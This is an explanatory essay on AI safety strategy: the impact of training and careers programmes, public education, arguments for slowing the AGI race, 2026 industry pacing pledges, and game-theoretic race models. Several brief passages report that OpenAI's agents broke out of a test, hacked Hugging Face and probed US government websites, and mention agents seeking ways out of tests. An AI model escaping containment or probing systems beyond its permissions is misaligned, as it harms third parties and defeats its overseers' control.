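BlueDot Impact reports that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. If that were true of everyone it has trained, about 2,500 people would have found such roles, which would be a very large share of the few thousand people BlueDot estimates are working to make AI go well. The 25 per cent may describe only some groups of graduates, or "impactful" may cover jobs that the estimate of the field leaves out. Earlier, when BlueDot had trained 7,000 people, it said that hundreds of its graduates were at organisations such as Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

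Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 headhunting searches and learnt of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. It also knew of 142 people who found a position through its job board in 2024. Its *Half-year update* describes a later survey of 91 organisations about the job board, which identified about 181 new placements. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, about 21 per cent of the top candidates had come through the board. 80,000 Hours thinks it misses many placements because people report them late or not at all. But the 45 organisations may be the ones that find the board most useful.

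Of these figures, the 24 placements come closest to measuring counterfactual impact, because they leave out people who would have got the job without the search. They still do not show how much each placement mattered, which depends partly on who would have been hired instead.

Suppose a safety group is hiring one person to test models. Priya, who has just finished a course, gets the job over Tom, who would have done it 80 per cent as well. If Tom stays at his bank, hiring Priya adds only a fifth of her work to AI safety. If he takes another safety job that would have stayed empty, the field gains the equivalent of all her work, because his work in the second job makes up for what he would have done in the first. If Priya would have applied without taking the course, none of this gain is due to the course.

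Courses therefore do most good when employers have jobs they cannot fill. BlueDot's chief executive argues that talent is the bottleneck in AI safety. But employers in the job-board survey received more weak applicants than in 2024, and their satisfaction with the board stayed at 8 out of 10, which suggests that strong candidates are scarcer than candidates in general. If so, a course that makes a good engineer excellent may be worth more than one that persuades ten more beginners to apply. BlueDot's grants for new projects could also help by creating jobs for its graduates.

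Several organisations may count the same person as a success, so adding up their figures could count one career several times. ML4Good, which runs nine-day bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step such as a BlueDot course, according to *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!* A bootcamp graduate might then join a nine-week research fellowship at Pivotal Research in London. *Inside Pivotal*, by Pivotal Research and BlueDot Impact, mentions that some past fellows went on to MATS, another research programme, and that several founded safety organisations. If a fellow who took this route later found a job through 80,000 Hours, four or five organisations could reasonably report her as a success.

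Placing a graduate in a job can also do harm. BlueDot's graduates include staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where a person may work on safety, capability or both. 80,000 Hours itself says that people can do a large amount of accidental harm at AI companies. Counts of new organisations are also an unreliable measure of success, since a safety start-up may close within a year or drift into selling training environments.

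A lottery would give better evidence. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for career advice and held 1,317 calls. It could choose at random among the applicants who only just qualified, and two years later compare the jobs of those it advised with those of the people it turned away. This would show whether a call changes what borderline applicants do, but not whether the people they beat to a job, like Tom, found other useful work.

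### Informing the public and officials

People who teach the public reach a much larger audience but know even less about the results. In 2025, 80,000 Hours started a video channel about AI. Its first long video was a 34-minute explanation of *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of very fast AI progress. The video had nearly two million views in its first week, and 80,000 Hours later put the total at 5.1 million. View counts do not show whether anyone understood the scenario, believed it or acted on it.

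Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsorship of YouTube videos. The campaigns mostly reached at least as many people as it had expected, but an analysis in 2025 suggested that they were an expensive way to find people who might go on to do especially useful work. It cut its yearly marketing budget from about $3 million to about $1 million. That was sensible for an organisation that wants to fill jobs, but it is weaker evidence about public education. A viewer who stays in her job as a dentist may still vote differently or write to her representative, which a measure of career changes would miss.

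The public seems to know little about the most advanced AI systems. In October 2026, five months after he joined Anthropic, Karpathy gave rough estimates of how people use AI. He put about 6 billion people in the group that had barely used a language model, between 1 and 2 billion in the group that used free tools for simple tasks, and about 20 million in the group that used the best available models for professional work in programming and mathematics. Only about 5,000 people, inside the labs, saw the most advanced systems. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him describing that last group as "experiencing the vertigo of the curve going vertical". If he is right about the gap, voters are judging AI mainly by versions far behind the ones that worry or excite the people who build them.

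Officials are a smaller audience and can act sooner. BlueDot Impact says its students range from technical staff at frontier developers to government policymakers, and it offers a course on how governments can steer AI. For example, a week's course could teach a civil servant with six weeks to write rules for AI agents in hospitals to ask how a hospital will notice when an agent has gone beyond its instructions. She could put that question into the rules the same month. If she takes the course after the rules are final, she may have to wait years for a revision, and by then she may have moved to another department. When educators choose whom to teach, how soon a student will next make a decision may therefore matter as much as the student's seniority.

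### Whether education pays off too late

The main objection to education is that AGI may arrive before students can use what they have learnt. An eighteen-year-old who begins a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030, and a doctorate would take her well into the period when 80,000 Hours thinks AGI is more likely to arrive than before 2030. How much a founder should discount these delayed benefits depends on how likely she thinks AGI is to arrive by different dates.

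Short courses help people start safety work sooner. A BlueDot course takes 25 to 40 hours, and a student can finish it in a week. If she then gets a safety job within six months and AGI arrives in two years, she has about eighteen months to do useful work. But many people need more than one course. Someone who missed the July deadline for ML4Good's autumn bootcamps in 2026 would have had to wait for a later round, and a fellowship after that takes another nine weeks. With gaps between the stages, a student could easily start a job more than a year after her first course.

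Mid-career recruits can often skip some of these stages. 80,000 Hours assumes that older people can often contribute sooner, though it thinks younger people are more willing to change careers. A network engineer at a bank may have spent fifteen years keeping sensitive computers off the internet, which is the task that went wrong in Irregular's tests. She could learn in a few weeks how AI agents look for ways out of a test, whereas a student would also have to learn what she already knows about networks. Because that knowledge takes years to gain, educators cannot easily increase the number of people like her, and AI developers may offer her more money than a small safety group can.

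Even a quick course is of little use if AI can soon do the job it prepares people for. In the same post about the gap in public knowledge, Karpathy wrote that advanced AI could now finish some tasks in weeks that might have taken the industry's most experienced people years. The staff of 80,000 Hours think careers will remain a good way to influence the world even if AI research is automated in the next few years. This is most believable for people with the authority to make decisions, such as a regulator who can refuse a licence. An AI system might analyse the application better than she does, but it would not have her power to refuse it. Someone who has just learnt to write safety tests by hand is less protected, unless she can move on to checking the tests that AI writes.

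Karpathy argued that education would keep its value after AGI because people would enjoy it. "Pre-AGI education is useful. Post-AGI education is fun," he told Patel. He pointed out that people still lift weights for health and enjoyment, even though machines now do the heavy lifting. He expected good AI tutors to make learning so easy that people would pick up several languages for pleasure.

Patel asked how that would keep people in control of AI. Karpathy answered that people who understood a lot could still help advance things during a transitional period, but that this would probably end. In the long term, he said, trying to keep up was "a losing game". By his account, then, people can always enjoy learning, but it gives them influence only during the transition.

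That difference affects when a founder should start. If she wants people to enjoy learning after AGI, she has little reason to hurry, since AI tutors will be better by then and people will have more free time. If she wants people to have some influence over the transition, she has to teach them before it ends, with the courses and teachers available now.

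## The case for slowing the race instead of adapting to it

Founders who build capability, safety products or courses mostly take the speed of AI development as given. Others in the field think the speed depends partly on what companies, governments and voters believe about the race. They think a small organisation can do more by changing those beliefs, or the rules, than by finding a place in the race.

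### How talk of a race can help to make one

This criticism predates ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of describing AI development as a race, as well as the risks of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. They accepted that the description had some basis, since research groups were competing for a few talented people and China had announced ambitious goals for AI. But they looked for ways to describe the rush that would encourage collaboration.

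A mistaken belief in a race can have the same effects as a correct one. Suppose two laboratories each plan six months of tests for a new model. Each hears a rumour that the other will skip its tests, and cuts its own to two months. Both are now hurrying because of the rumour, and each can cite the other's shorter tests as proof that it was true.

Later critics focused on governments. Chatham House (2023), a British policy institute, disputed four core assumptions of AI policy, including that AI development is a race among states. It warned that policies based on assumptions far from the facts can do harm. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 and found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment showed that it was racing to AGI.

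That finding does not apply to companies, which do compete for staff and customers. But belief in a race helped create their rivalry too, since DeepMind gained a new competitor because Altman wanted someone to beat Google to AGI.

### Whether winning is worth it

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the most detailed argument against racing and addresses it to governments, above all the American one. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive domain, and counts a country as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to develop AGI before anyone else. The usual reason for racing is that AGI might give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate every other country.

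Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the racing view as a payoff table, which they revise twice. The figures below are what one country gets in each situation.

| | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

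In the first row, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The first revision lowers the payoff when both race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AGI could still cause a catastrophe even if safety research deals with the danger of AI that pursues its own goals, as advocates of racing often assume it will. Whoever controls well-behaved AGI might misuse it, or a country that fears losing the race might attack first. They also think racing makes safety research less useful. A test that finds a model dangerous helps only if the developer can then hold the model back, which is hard in a race. If racing doubles the speed of development,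 researchers get half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

The second revision lowers the benefit of winning. A country might need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, and a large lead is hard to keep because a rival can steal the model, copy some of its abilities by distillation, or sabotage the data centre. For the same reasons, second place is less frightening, since a country slightly behind could catch up. AI that rapidly improves itself might produce a large enough lead, but would also increase the risk that no human controls the result.

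Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but on their own figures this is a weak result. In the last row, racing and holding back have the same payoff if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing pays 1 and holding back pays 0. A country that could not influence its rival would therefore lose nothing by racing.

The argument works only if one side's choice affects the other's. Let *p* be the chance that the rival races if the country holds back, and *q* the chance that it races if the country races. Holding back is worth 3 − 3*p* on average and racing is worth 3 − 2*q*, so holding back is better when *p* is less than two-thirds of *q*. If racing would make the rival certain to race, the country should hold back as long as *p* is below two-thirds. If *p* and *q* are equal, holding back is never better. The two-thirds figure is only an illustration,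 because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their payoffs to show only an order of preference.

They think a country's choice strongly influences its rival's. A country that races persuades its rival that racing is necessary, while one that holds back can offer an agreement or threaten a response. They also mention, but don't develop, the idea that human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, the payoff when both race could fall below zero, and a country would do better to hold back even if its rival was certain to race.

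### What a small organisation would do instead

The argument about governments doesn't apply directly to a ten-person company, which cannot change Beijing's expectations by declining to build a product. People who want to slow the race still conclude that founders should avoid ventures that bring more money and talent into AI, and should work on public advocacy, policy or verification.

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish it from enforcement, which penalises cheating, and think both would make cooperation more likely. If two countries agreed to limit the training of very large models, each would want to check the other's data centres, but neither would want to reveal its trade secrets. A small technical group could design a way to carry out these checks without exposing the secrets, and test it at a single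 data centre years before any treaty existed.

Some people in AI safety hold the stricter view that any AI start-up does harm, because it increases investment in AI and so brings AGI closer. The mechanism is plausible, since a successful start-up encourages investors to fund others, and if it runs on a frontier developer's model, the fees it pays help to pay for the next model.

The claim is more convincing about the industry than about any one founder, though. Suppose a start-up that keeps records for dentists pays $400,000 a year to use Claude. Anthropic, with revenue of about $81 billion a year in late 2026, takes in that much every two and a half minutes. If the dentists would otherwise have bought a similar product that also ran on Claude, the start-up adds almost nothing to that revenue. But ten thousand such start-ups would pay $4 billion, or nearly 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue.

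Others reply that the harm comes from the few start-ups that bet on building very powerful AGI or that speed up AI research itself. Companies such as Midjourney and Suno, which generate pictures and music, may attract some investment to AI, but they mostly do good as ordinary companies do, by making things people want.

This reply contains a warning for founders who expect AGI soon. They know, or believe they know, something that other entrepreneurs don't, and the most profitable way to use it may be to build the few products that do the damage. Anyone might start a business making the dentists' software, but people who have spent years worrying about automated AI research are more likely than others to think of building training environments for it.

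### What developers said and did in 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a public statement about slowing AI development, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. One copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

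The signatories wanted the ability to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They also disagreed with one another. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. In statements quoted by Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing but did not promise to do anything.

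Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI was increasingly being used to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought a pause had made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models could teach them a great deal, so he believed an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

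The Anthropic CEO's essay proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the essay but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead choose not to release what they had developed.

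Developers stopped some work that year. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Associated Press reported a wider pause in September, after OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. These pauses delayed the companies' work, so they are better evidence of restraint than a signature. But each company acted alone, in response to its own failures, and could resume when it chose. Both companies released new flagship models in November.

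Executives from six rivals (OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta) went to the White House on 29 September and signed its Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the companies did promise to adopt the controls whether or not they become law.

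Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, so a developer could comply fully and still race as hard as before.

### What has followed since October

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February 2027. One of its stated purposes is to keep America leading the world in AI, so its report may not favour slowing down.

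In a sequel published in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement completely, and pace the frontier more generally. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

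These are proposals. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is among the easiest of the developers' statements about pacing for an outsider to check, but Anthropic could withdraw it, as it did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause. A law would be harder to escape, which is presumably why Amodei now asks for one.

Two critics doubt that Anthropic should lead this effort. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

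The other critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, attacks Anthropic's strategy itself. Amodei says that Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices, partly because recruits who turn them down cite those practices as the reason. He admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that the influence doesn't justify the acceleration if even the best safety practices are inadequate, and that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place.

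### The case against holding back

The example of the dentists' software shows the first difficulty with abstaining. If the founder never starts the company, she gives up her income and whatever good the product would have done, but AGI arrives at practically the same time. A founder who declines to build safety tools gives up more, because a less careful company may supply the same customers.

Rivals abroad may also continue, since American rules do not bind Chinese developers. Some years ago, Alexander called China the biggest problem for any plan to regulate AI research in a post on Astral Codex Ten. He thought an agreement with China sounded very hard, but he conceded that AI policy experts had a point when they asked whether it was harder than aligning superintelligence.

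Both governments reacted badly to Amodei's September essay. Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown does not let Beijing overtake the United States. China has little reason to trust an offer to slow down together when it comes with a plan to keep China behind. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

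Campaigners may also lose influence over the industry. Alexander thought a campaign to shame AI companies would hand the lead to careless ones. He thought it might also lead developers to stop funding safety teams and giving them access to new models, which they were doing because they liked AI safety. He also feared that ordinary AI researchers, who were neutral or friendly at the time, would come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

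The events of July 2026 count against part of that warning. The Decoder reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the employees' statement, and its signatories included some of the most senior researchers in the industry. So outside groups can raise the subject of slowing down without turning the whole profession against them. But their request was mild, and a campaign to stop the signatories' own employers from training new models might get a very different reception.

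### Acting alone and acting together

Much of the case against holding back is about one party stopping while the others carry on, and that party gets 0 in every row of the payoff table. This is a good reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't justify rejecting an agreement under which both sides stop and get 3.

Suppose twenty boats fish in a bay, and together they catch more than the stock can replace. If one owner keeps her boat in port, the others take most of the fish she leaves, and the stock collapses anyway. She is right both to keep fishing and to vote for a quota, and there is no inconsistency in doing both. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI described AI in similar terms when he signed the July statement. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* quotes his comment that individual companies and countries gain by accelerating, even if humanity would be better off without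 everything arriving at once.

An opponent of the quota would instead have to show, for instance, that owners would land fish at night or that boats from the next bay would ignore the rule. The corresponding doubts about AI are serious. Nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm that a rival country has slowed down, and Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. But a small organisation can work on these problems without training a model, for example by developing methods of inspection or drafting the legal exemption that companies would need.

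A founder who decides not to open a start-up withholds only the fees it would have paid to AGI developers, which has little effect on the industry. An advocate has only a small chance of changing a law, but if she succeeds, a limit on the pace of development would apply to every developer within the law's reach.

Rules can also favour the companies they are meant to restrain. Alexander imagined a law allowing only three large companies to research AGI, slowly and carefully, and expected them to be delighted. He disliked the idea but was prepared to accept it. Smaller firms would have more reason to object, especially if the same law made them pay for audits designed for a company with billions in revenue. A non-profit that helps draft a law to slow AGI development should check which developers it would cover and whether a firm with fifteen engineers could afford to comply.

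## Whether another competitor makes the race more dangerous

People who want to slow the race often assume that each new developer makes it more dangerous. Economists and game theorists have examined that assumption with formal models, in which they write down what each developer wants and work out what it would do. The models give conflicting results, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what decides the race and who causes a disaster. Nobody can test these models on real attempts to build AGI, so the percentages below are consequences of each model's assumptions, not forecasts.

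### How a rival wears down safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that much of the later work builds on or disputes. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning how good it is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*.
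- *µ* (the Greek letter mu) sets how much capability matters. If *µ* is high, teams differ widely in skill and a team gains little by skimping. If it is low, skimping can easily decide the race.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

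A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Two bitter rivals (*n* = 2, *e* = 1), with *µ* = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.49, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so its expected payoff rises by 0.005. But it wins about half the time, and its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster when it wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

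If both teams had started at a safety level of 0.8, the same small cut would have gained a team 0.008 and lost it 0.005, so both would have kept cutting until they reached 0.5. In general the teams settle at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which is 50 per cent for these two rivals.

A third team raises the chance of disaster to 67 per cent. Each team now expects to win only one race in three, so its own poor precautions are less likely to matter, but it gains as much as before by skimping on them. With five teams the chance is 80 per cent. A team with no rival would have no reason to skimp, so the second team adds the most risk and each later one adds less. An eleventh team would raise the chance of disaster from 90 per cent to just under 91.

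Lower enmity has the opposite effect. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, the two teams in the example choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging. A merger would also leave fewer teams.

### When more competitors make the race safer

Another competitor can make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In that case only weak teams take large risks, since strong ones expect to win anyway. With more teams, it is less likely that all are weak, so the winner is more likely to be strong and careful.

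Which effect is larger depends on *µ*. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent. With *µ* = 5, where skill matters far more than skimping, the same change lowers it from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. The near tie between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2026 looks more like the low-*µ* case, because skipping a test is more likely to decide who comes first when differences in skill are small. But public scores cover only released models, so they are weak evidence of how far apart the companies are.

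Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two can be the worst number of competitors. He assumes that every developer ends up with a product and that these products then compete for a prize. Looser restrictions make a product stronger but a catastrophe more likely, and the least restricted product determines the risk for everyone. In equilibrium, all developers choose equally loose restrictions, because a developer that is more careful than its rivals loses sales without making anyone safer.

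In one of Polborn's examples, the prize is worth a tenth as much to a developer as avoiding the catastrophe, and a stronger product has a moderate advantage. Two competitors then accept a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe, and five accept 4.5 per cent. A developer with many rivals is less likely to win by loosening its restrictions slightly, but it would lose just as much in a catastrophe.

The table compares these cases using the formulas in the two papers. In both columns for a winner-takes-all race, the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

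| Number of competitors | Winner takes all, no team knows any capability (*e* = 1, *µ* = 1) | Winner takes all, each team knows its own capability (*e* = 0.5, *µ* = 5) | Several products compete for a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 80% | 1.3% | 4.5% |

The last column offers a founder little reassurance because it gives only the safest equilibrium. Polborn shows that there is always another in which everyone is as reckless as possible. If the rest are reckless, a developer gains nothing by being careful alone. His result also requires that no competitor values winning more than it fears the catastrophe.

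How much the newcomer wants to win also matters, because the competitor that most wants to win sets the level of risk for all. In Polborn's example, adding a third developer like the first two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 6.7 to 6.1 per cent, but his formula gives 22 per cent if the third values the prize five times as highly. Founders who enter a race because they think victory decides the future of humanity may well value winning far more than their rivals do.

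New developers also usually start behind. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In its model of two competitors, the race becomes more dangerous as safety depends more on the loser's precautions. Competitors who are behind tend to take fewer precautions, and each competitor is tempted to rely on the other's. If losers can also cause a disaster, a small laboratory with almost no chance of reaching AGI first could still add to the danger, for example by releasing a barely tested model.

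### Resources, negative value and credible promises

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), written a year after Polborn's paper on two competitors, presents a model in which more firms make the race more dangerous. Each firm divides limited money and staff between speed and safety. Spending more on safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but it delays AGI and lowers the firm's chance of reaching it first.

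They compare industries that have the same total resources but different numbers of firms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,200 researchers work on AGI. A single firm might put 400 of them on speed and 800 on safety. Three rival firms with 400 researchers each might put 250 each on speed for fear of losing, for a total of 750. With more firms, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

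This comparison holds total resources fixed, so it fits a new laboratory that recruits its researchers from existing ones. A laboratory that attracts investors who would otherwise have stayed out of AI increases the total.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, a number of competing firms above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rivals, while a catastrophe costs every firm 20, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent, building AGI is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If competition pushes the chance up to 40 per cent, building it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. But if a rival would otherwise build it at the same risk, staying out is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8, so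 the firm still does better by building.

Every firm would now prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm whose rival builds it gets −8, because the firm shares the catastrophe and has no chance of the prize. Racing gets it −2, so it keeps racing. Like the boat owner who keeps fishing but votes for a quota, its executives could sincerely ask for rules that bind everyone.

In this model, giving firms more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical market size. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may make the outcome safer when there are few competitors, since each firm can do more safety work alongside its work on speed. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Applying that advice would require knowing which side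 of the critical size the industry is on, and nobody has a good way to find out.

One firm can sometimes improve the race by committing to go slowly. If its rivals believe the promise, they have less reason to hurry, and all of them can end up better off. But the promise has to be hard to break. A rival that had slowed down because it trusted Anthropic's pledge to pause would have made a mistake, since Anthropic later abandoned the pledge.

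Firms can also make promises about profits instead of speed. Under a windfall clause, they agree in advance to share part of any extreme profits they make from AI, so each has less to lose if a rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such pledges to the model of Armstrong and colleagues and concludes that firms which sign early would not want to back out once they learned more about their rivals. Even a late agreement could leave both firms and society better off. These results describe firms' incentives within the model, and a real company with shareholders would still need a contract that a court could enforce.

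A new competitor can help if it is cautious enough. In work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government project designed to put safety before speed can offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more cautious. One plausible reason is that a firm has less to fear from losing to a careful competitor than to a reckless one. A private laboratory with good intentions may not have the same effect, because the history of OpenAI and Anthropic gives rivals little reason to assume that it would stay cautious.

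### When companies would slow down by themselves

These results come from models in which each developer chooses once. Real developers can watch one another and respond, so restraint may be easier to maintain than the models imply. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study that possibility in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time.

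In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed in developing AI. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety researchers can handle. Once it passes that limit, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the chance can grow as the AI gets further past the limit.

The firms weigh faster profit growth against the risk of disaster. Suppose, to simplify, that their profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both race, and that safety knowledge improves at half their top speed. If both slow down to match it, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year. Racing therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both firms do better by slowing down if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 10 per cent a year. If safety knowledge improved at nine-tenths of their top speed, racing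 would add only 2 points, and both would do better by slowing down if the risk were above about 2 per cent a year.

Both firms may be better off pacing themselves and still be tempted to race ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when the danger is low, and that only pacing is stable when it is high. Under pacing, the leader goes only a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then waits for safety knowledge or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other.

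In this model, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, which counts against the objection that safety work helps developers race. But it never eliminates the danger of a race. Even if safety knowledge improved almost as fast as the firms could develop AI, both might still race because each expected the other to.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is much less hopeful about voluntary restraint. He models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In his main example, three competing laboratories get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule that set the best common share for all three would lengthen the period to 69 months and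 cut the chance to about 4 per cent.

Gan attributes the difference to the contest for commercial leadership and to each laboratory counting only its own share of the loss, although its speed endangers all three. To compare these causes, he asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the risk from each month, before a laboratory would accept it. Without the contest, a laboratory would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.75 per cent. The competing laboratories require a reduction of at least 8.3 per cent.

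The common rule would have to be very strict. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that halved the share of its computing power used for capability research would soon make up much of the loss and finish only four months later. By his formula, stretching the time to finish from 18 months to 69 would mean cutting that share from 50 per cent to about 0.06 per cent, which would nearly stop capability research while letting safety work continue.

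Adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the total hazard for a given research share stays the same. If each laboratory instead brings its own hazard, each may do less research as others join, but the overall risk still rises in Gan's examples. If only one laboratory adopts the common share, it achieves much less than a rule for all would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan expects that the White House accord won't slow the race either.

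His results depend heavily on his inputs. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted the strength of the contest until the laboratories in his model chose to spend half their computing power on research. This method attributes to the contest all the speed that the other causes cannot explain, so it does not show that the contest drives real laboratories. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces the research share he assumed.

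In Gan's model, laboratories keep racing at a level of danger that might lead the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model to slow down, largely because Gan's laboratories cannot respond to one another during the race. When firms can respond, one that speeds up has to consider that its rival will too. Actual developers can respond, but only to what they can see. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide a new AI model until release, because it can build up a lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators who see unreleased models might therefore help slow the race, if rivals learn something from the evaluators.

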